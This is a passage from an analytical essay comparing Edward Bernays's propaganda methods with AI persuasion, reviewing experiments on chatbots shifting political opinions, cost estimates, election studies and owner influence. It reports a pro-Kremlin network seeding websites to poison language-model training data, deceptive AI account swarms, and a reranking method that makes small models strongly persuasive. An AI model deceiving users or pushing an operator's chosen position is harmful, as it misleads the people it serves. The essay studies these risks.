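Williams would presumably answer worries about ownership by saying that competition keeps owners from distorting answers, a safeguard Lippmann sought through tenure. That is plausible where customers can check the answers. If a chatbot gives bad advice on repairing a boiler, the user finds out and may switch to another company. Few users can check an answer about a distant war, so a company loses less by getting it wrong, and a government may care a great deal about what the chatbot tells them. The Grok episodes also cast some doubt on the claim that concern for reputation restrains owners.

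Even a scrupulous company could repeat other people's falsehoods. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin operation, the "Pravda" network, that copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant for programs that collect training text for language models.

Agreement with experts has its own dangers, as Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) points out, though it is broadly sympathetic to the idea. On a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90% of American television news viewers were watching one of three networks, all of which relied heavily on official sources. This produced wide agreement on basic facts, but it also helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies." Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots could reduce the variety of views in society.

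The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken experts' hold on the market for ideas. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered questioners by citing his own credentials. Page and Williams may both be right, because someone who can ask a chatbot what other scientists think has less reason to defer to one confident expert but may rely more on the consensus among the others.

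### What happens to Bernays's safeguards

Bernays's safeguards were rival persuaders, professional restraint and, less firmly, openness about who was behind a message. Schroeder and colleagues expect rivals to survive, but not on equal terms. They argue that well-meaning campaigners can't just answer an AI swarm with their own, because it would be unethical for them to use the deception that makes swarms effective, and because platforms often reward outrage over civility. This is a problem for Bernays's advice that responsible leaders should master the techniques and outmanoeuvre their opponents. A swarm works by hiding its source, so Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated fake accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Professional restraint offers little help, since a swarm's operator may not need to hire any professionals.

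Chatbot users know which company is speaking but usually not what instructions it has given the bot. They can compare its answers with those of another company's chatbot, but the second opinion may not be independent. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok now supplies more than three-quarters of the suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, and that ChatGPT's answers can draw on the site. Without an independent check, restraint is largely up to the chatbot's owner. Kunievsky assumes that elites have no scruples about persuasion and that only rivalry restrains them, which happens reliably only while changing minds is expensive.

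Williams also relies on competition, but between companies that want to sell accurate answers. If he is right, self-interest will produce the restraint that Bernays asked of professionals. The public would then depend on a few firms continuing to find accuracy profitable, including on subjects where customers can't tell whether an answer is accurate.

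## How far AI can move mass opinion

### Bernays's record

People who fear AI and people who are hopeful about it both assume that engineered persuasion works, but most of the evidence that it worked for Bernays comes from Bernays himself.

Bernays's best-known campaign was for the American Tobacco Company, whose president wanted to end the taboo against women smoking in public. He consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, who told him that cigarettes could become women's "torches of freedom". On Easter Sunday 1929, ten young women lit cigarettes and walked down Fifth Avenue in New York. In a 1965 memoir, which American Heritage quotes, Bernays wrote that he had found a way to help break the taboo.

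Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays’s 1929 “Torches of Freedom” march*, checked this story against more than 250 newspaper articles, many of them from Bernays's own scrapbooks. Bernays staged the march as carefully as he said, and the coverage was substantial but much less celebratory than he claimed. Most of the clippings reprint the same few wire stories, and some editors called the march a publicity stunt. Murphree calls the idea that the press fell for it "a Bernays-driven myth", which historians repeated because they generally had no source but Bernays. Myers (2014) similarly complains that people who wrote early histories of public relations often gave themselves a prominent place in them.

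Murphree also doubts that the march persuaded many people, but newspaper clippings can't show how many women took up smoking. A reader might still have learned from a sceptical report that women could now smoke in the street.

Guatemala is a better case for Bernays's influence, because he had far fewer people to persuade. He worked for the United Fruit Company, which lost land under President Jacobo Árbenz's agrarian reform. Bernays took American journalists on tours of Guatemala and gave the press material that presented the Árbenz government as communist. In June 1954 a coup organised by the CIA removed Árbenz. President Eisenhower and a few officials made that decision, so the American public didn't have to want a coup or even know about one. Friendly coverage in a few leading papers could make intervention look reasonable in Washington. But the administration had its own reasons to fear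 communism in the region, and historians disagree about how much the company's efforts added.

To find out whether the 1929 march led women to buy more cigarettes, researchers would have to compare sales to women in cities where newspapers featured the story with sales to women in cities where they ignored it. They may never be able to, because few tobacconists are likely to have recorded which customers were women.

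### Persuasion in a single conversation

Researchers can test AI persuasion in a way that nobody tested Bernays's campaigns, by assigning people to a persuader at random and measuring their opinions before and afterwards. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

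The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt that stresses facts and evidence, instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

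Post-training is further training of a finished model towards a chosen behaviour. The method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without any AI company's permission.

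The gain from personalisation is small, though many writers, including Tufekci, expected targeting to make persuasion much more effective. This finding doesn't address her other worry, about the secrecy of targeted messages.

The number of checkable claims a model made helped persuasion most. Bernays wanted his engineer "powerfully equipped with facts", but many of the models' claims were wrong. Across the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% with the prompt that stressed facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people who started out opposed by an estimated 26.5 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive.

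The advantage of fact-heavy prompts may not generalize. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same prompt with American participants. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

Chatbots change opinions of candidates less than opinions of policies, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a 2025 study in *Nature* that tested chatbots during three election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a bot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump bot moved likely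 Harris voters 1.5 points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, and The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that roughly one in ten changed their stated vote. Voters already knew Trump and Harris unusually well, so the bots may have had less to add. Consistent with this explanation, a bot raised sceptics' support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

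*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people who didn't know whether their partner was human. On policy questions, AI beat random online workers by 8.2 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. After eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters still lost by about 4 points.

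The AI won because its replies were longer and faster. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its lead might therefore shrink in speech, where nobody can deliver words that quickly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* tested behaviour separately from attitudes, citing evidence from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that effects on the two can be unrelated. In the last of its four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, and about 7 pence more after talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

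Most of these gains faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable advantage. An effect of 1.9 points is far from control of the public mind, though it could matter in a close election if a campaign reached nearly everyone.

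All these experiments paid their participants, and most tested a single conversation. A better test would follow voters through a whole campaign and assign them to no conversations, one, or one a week, with either an AI or a human canvasser. It would show whether repetition makes the effects last or people get tired of listening.

### Reaching people

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can persuade but doubts that this will make as much difference as people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign first has to compete for their attention with everything else on the screen.

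*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading a voter. Simon quotes its range as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. At those prices, $1 million would persuade about 13,300 to 20,800 people through chatbots and 10,000 through traditional methods. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, in this case cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the study did not measure how people voted.

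The calculation starts from a survey in which a video and a chatbot each raised support by about five percentage points, measured a month later. People watch advertisements less attentively outside a survey, so Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of that effect. It would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, which costs $100 at $50 per thousand views. For the chatbot they kept the full five points, or one person in 20. A conversation cost $2.39 with paid participants from Prolific, a survey company, and $3.68 with people who clicked on an unpaid invitation on Meta, Facebook's parent company. Twenty conversations, enough to persuade one person, therefore cost about $48 or $74.

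The comparison therefore depends on discounting the advertisement's measured effect by 99% and the chatbot's not at all. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because field studies of campaigns usually find tiny effects. With the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making it much cheaper than the chatbot. Even if the 1% figure is right, the cheapest chatbot method loses its advantage once its real effect falls below 48% of the survey effect. Results with newer models are more favorable to chatbots. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots immediately raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

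A campaign couldn't persuade 20,800 people at the lowest price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so the campaign would run out of people to recruit after spending about $263,000 to persuade some 5,500 voters. Meta has far more users, but few of them want to discuss politics with a machine. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages. If one in 20 of those 73 changed their minds, the invitation would persuade about one in 2,300 people who saw it, slightly fewer than the advertisement.

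The cost calculation changes when people open an assistant to ask their own question. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents per conversation to run the model. If the assistant's owner didn't have to pay for attention and the effect were the same, persuading one person would cost about $1. The effect would probably be smaller, since a person asking who is on the ballot hasn't agreed to a long argument. Still, Simon's attention bottleneck restricts a campaign that has to find an audience much more than it restricts the owner of an assistant that already has one.

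Before the November 2026 US midterms, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Campaigns mostly used AI for advertising. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The money went on promotion, which ads need whether or not they are made with AI, so the figure fits Simon's view that attention is the expensive part. Neither the survey nor the spending total measures whether AI changed votes.

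A campaign could use precinct results to measure how much chatbots change votes. It could divide its precincts at random, spend the same amount per voter on chatbot invitations in some and on ordinary advertisements in others, leave the rest alone, and compare the results on election day. Researchers would then have voting data instead of guesses about how much to discount estimates of persuasion, though the data wouldn't cover people who consult an assistant on their own.

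### Who gains

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) discuss two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations might get the best systems first, or everyone might get them while the suppliers decide which positions the systems will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one. The choice of model already makes some difference. In the 2026 tests by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. None of the chatbots in the first of those tests refused to argue the side it was given, so suppliers were not restricting the positions argued there.

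An assistant can also influence people who think they are just getting help. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025), participants consulted a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant during political tasks. They moved towards a biased assistant's side, even when it was opposed to their own party. An assistant can have this effect without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai et al., 2024), 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with one of three ordinary models, none of which had instructions to favour anyone. The Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

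Other experiments suggest that AI persuasion could make people's beliefs more accurate. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), varied the AI's instructions to find out why. Shorter replies worked about as well. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade also worked about as well, reducing belief by 11.6 points. Only an AI that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse. This is close to rational persuasion, and it supports Williams's hope that chatbots can spread expert knowledge.

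But this doesn't mean that the truth has a built-in advantage, because Costello and colleagues have since shown that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. The experiments on bias and on conspiracy theories are therefore more consistent than they first appear. People tend to move towards the position of an assistant that sounds well informed, and its operator chooses that position.

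Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them might protect them. Such a warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, which tested persuasion about conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on policy issues with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. The difference in topic may explain the different results. If disclosure does weaken a message, dishonest operators have one more reason not to disclose.

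Bernays expected rivals to keep each other in check, but Kunievsky's model suggests that cheap persuasion weakens that check. The *Nature* results show that equal effort doesn't guarantee equal gains, since Harris would have gained more than Trump if both American campaigns had reached the same number of opposing voters. Even if the two sides' effects on opinion cancelled out, people could end up worse informed, because one side's false claims don't correct the other's. Someone who consults only one assistant may never hear from a rival.

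The midterms offer little evidence on whether AI-generated ads won votes. According to Nieman Lab, about 90% of these ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, but the Republicans might have won as many votes with ordinary ads.

An experiment on competition between AI assistants would give some voters an assistant that favours one side, some two assistants that favour opposite sides, and others a neutral one. In some of the groups with two assistants, one would be stronger than the other. Several months later, the experiment would test all the voters' knowledge and opinions. If voters with two assistants held the same views as those with the neutral one but knew less, competition would have protected the election result but left voters less informed.
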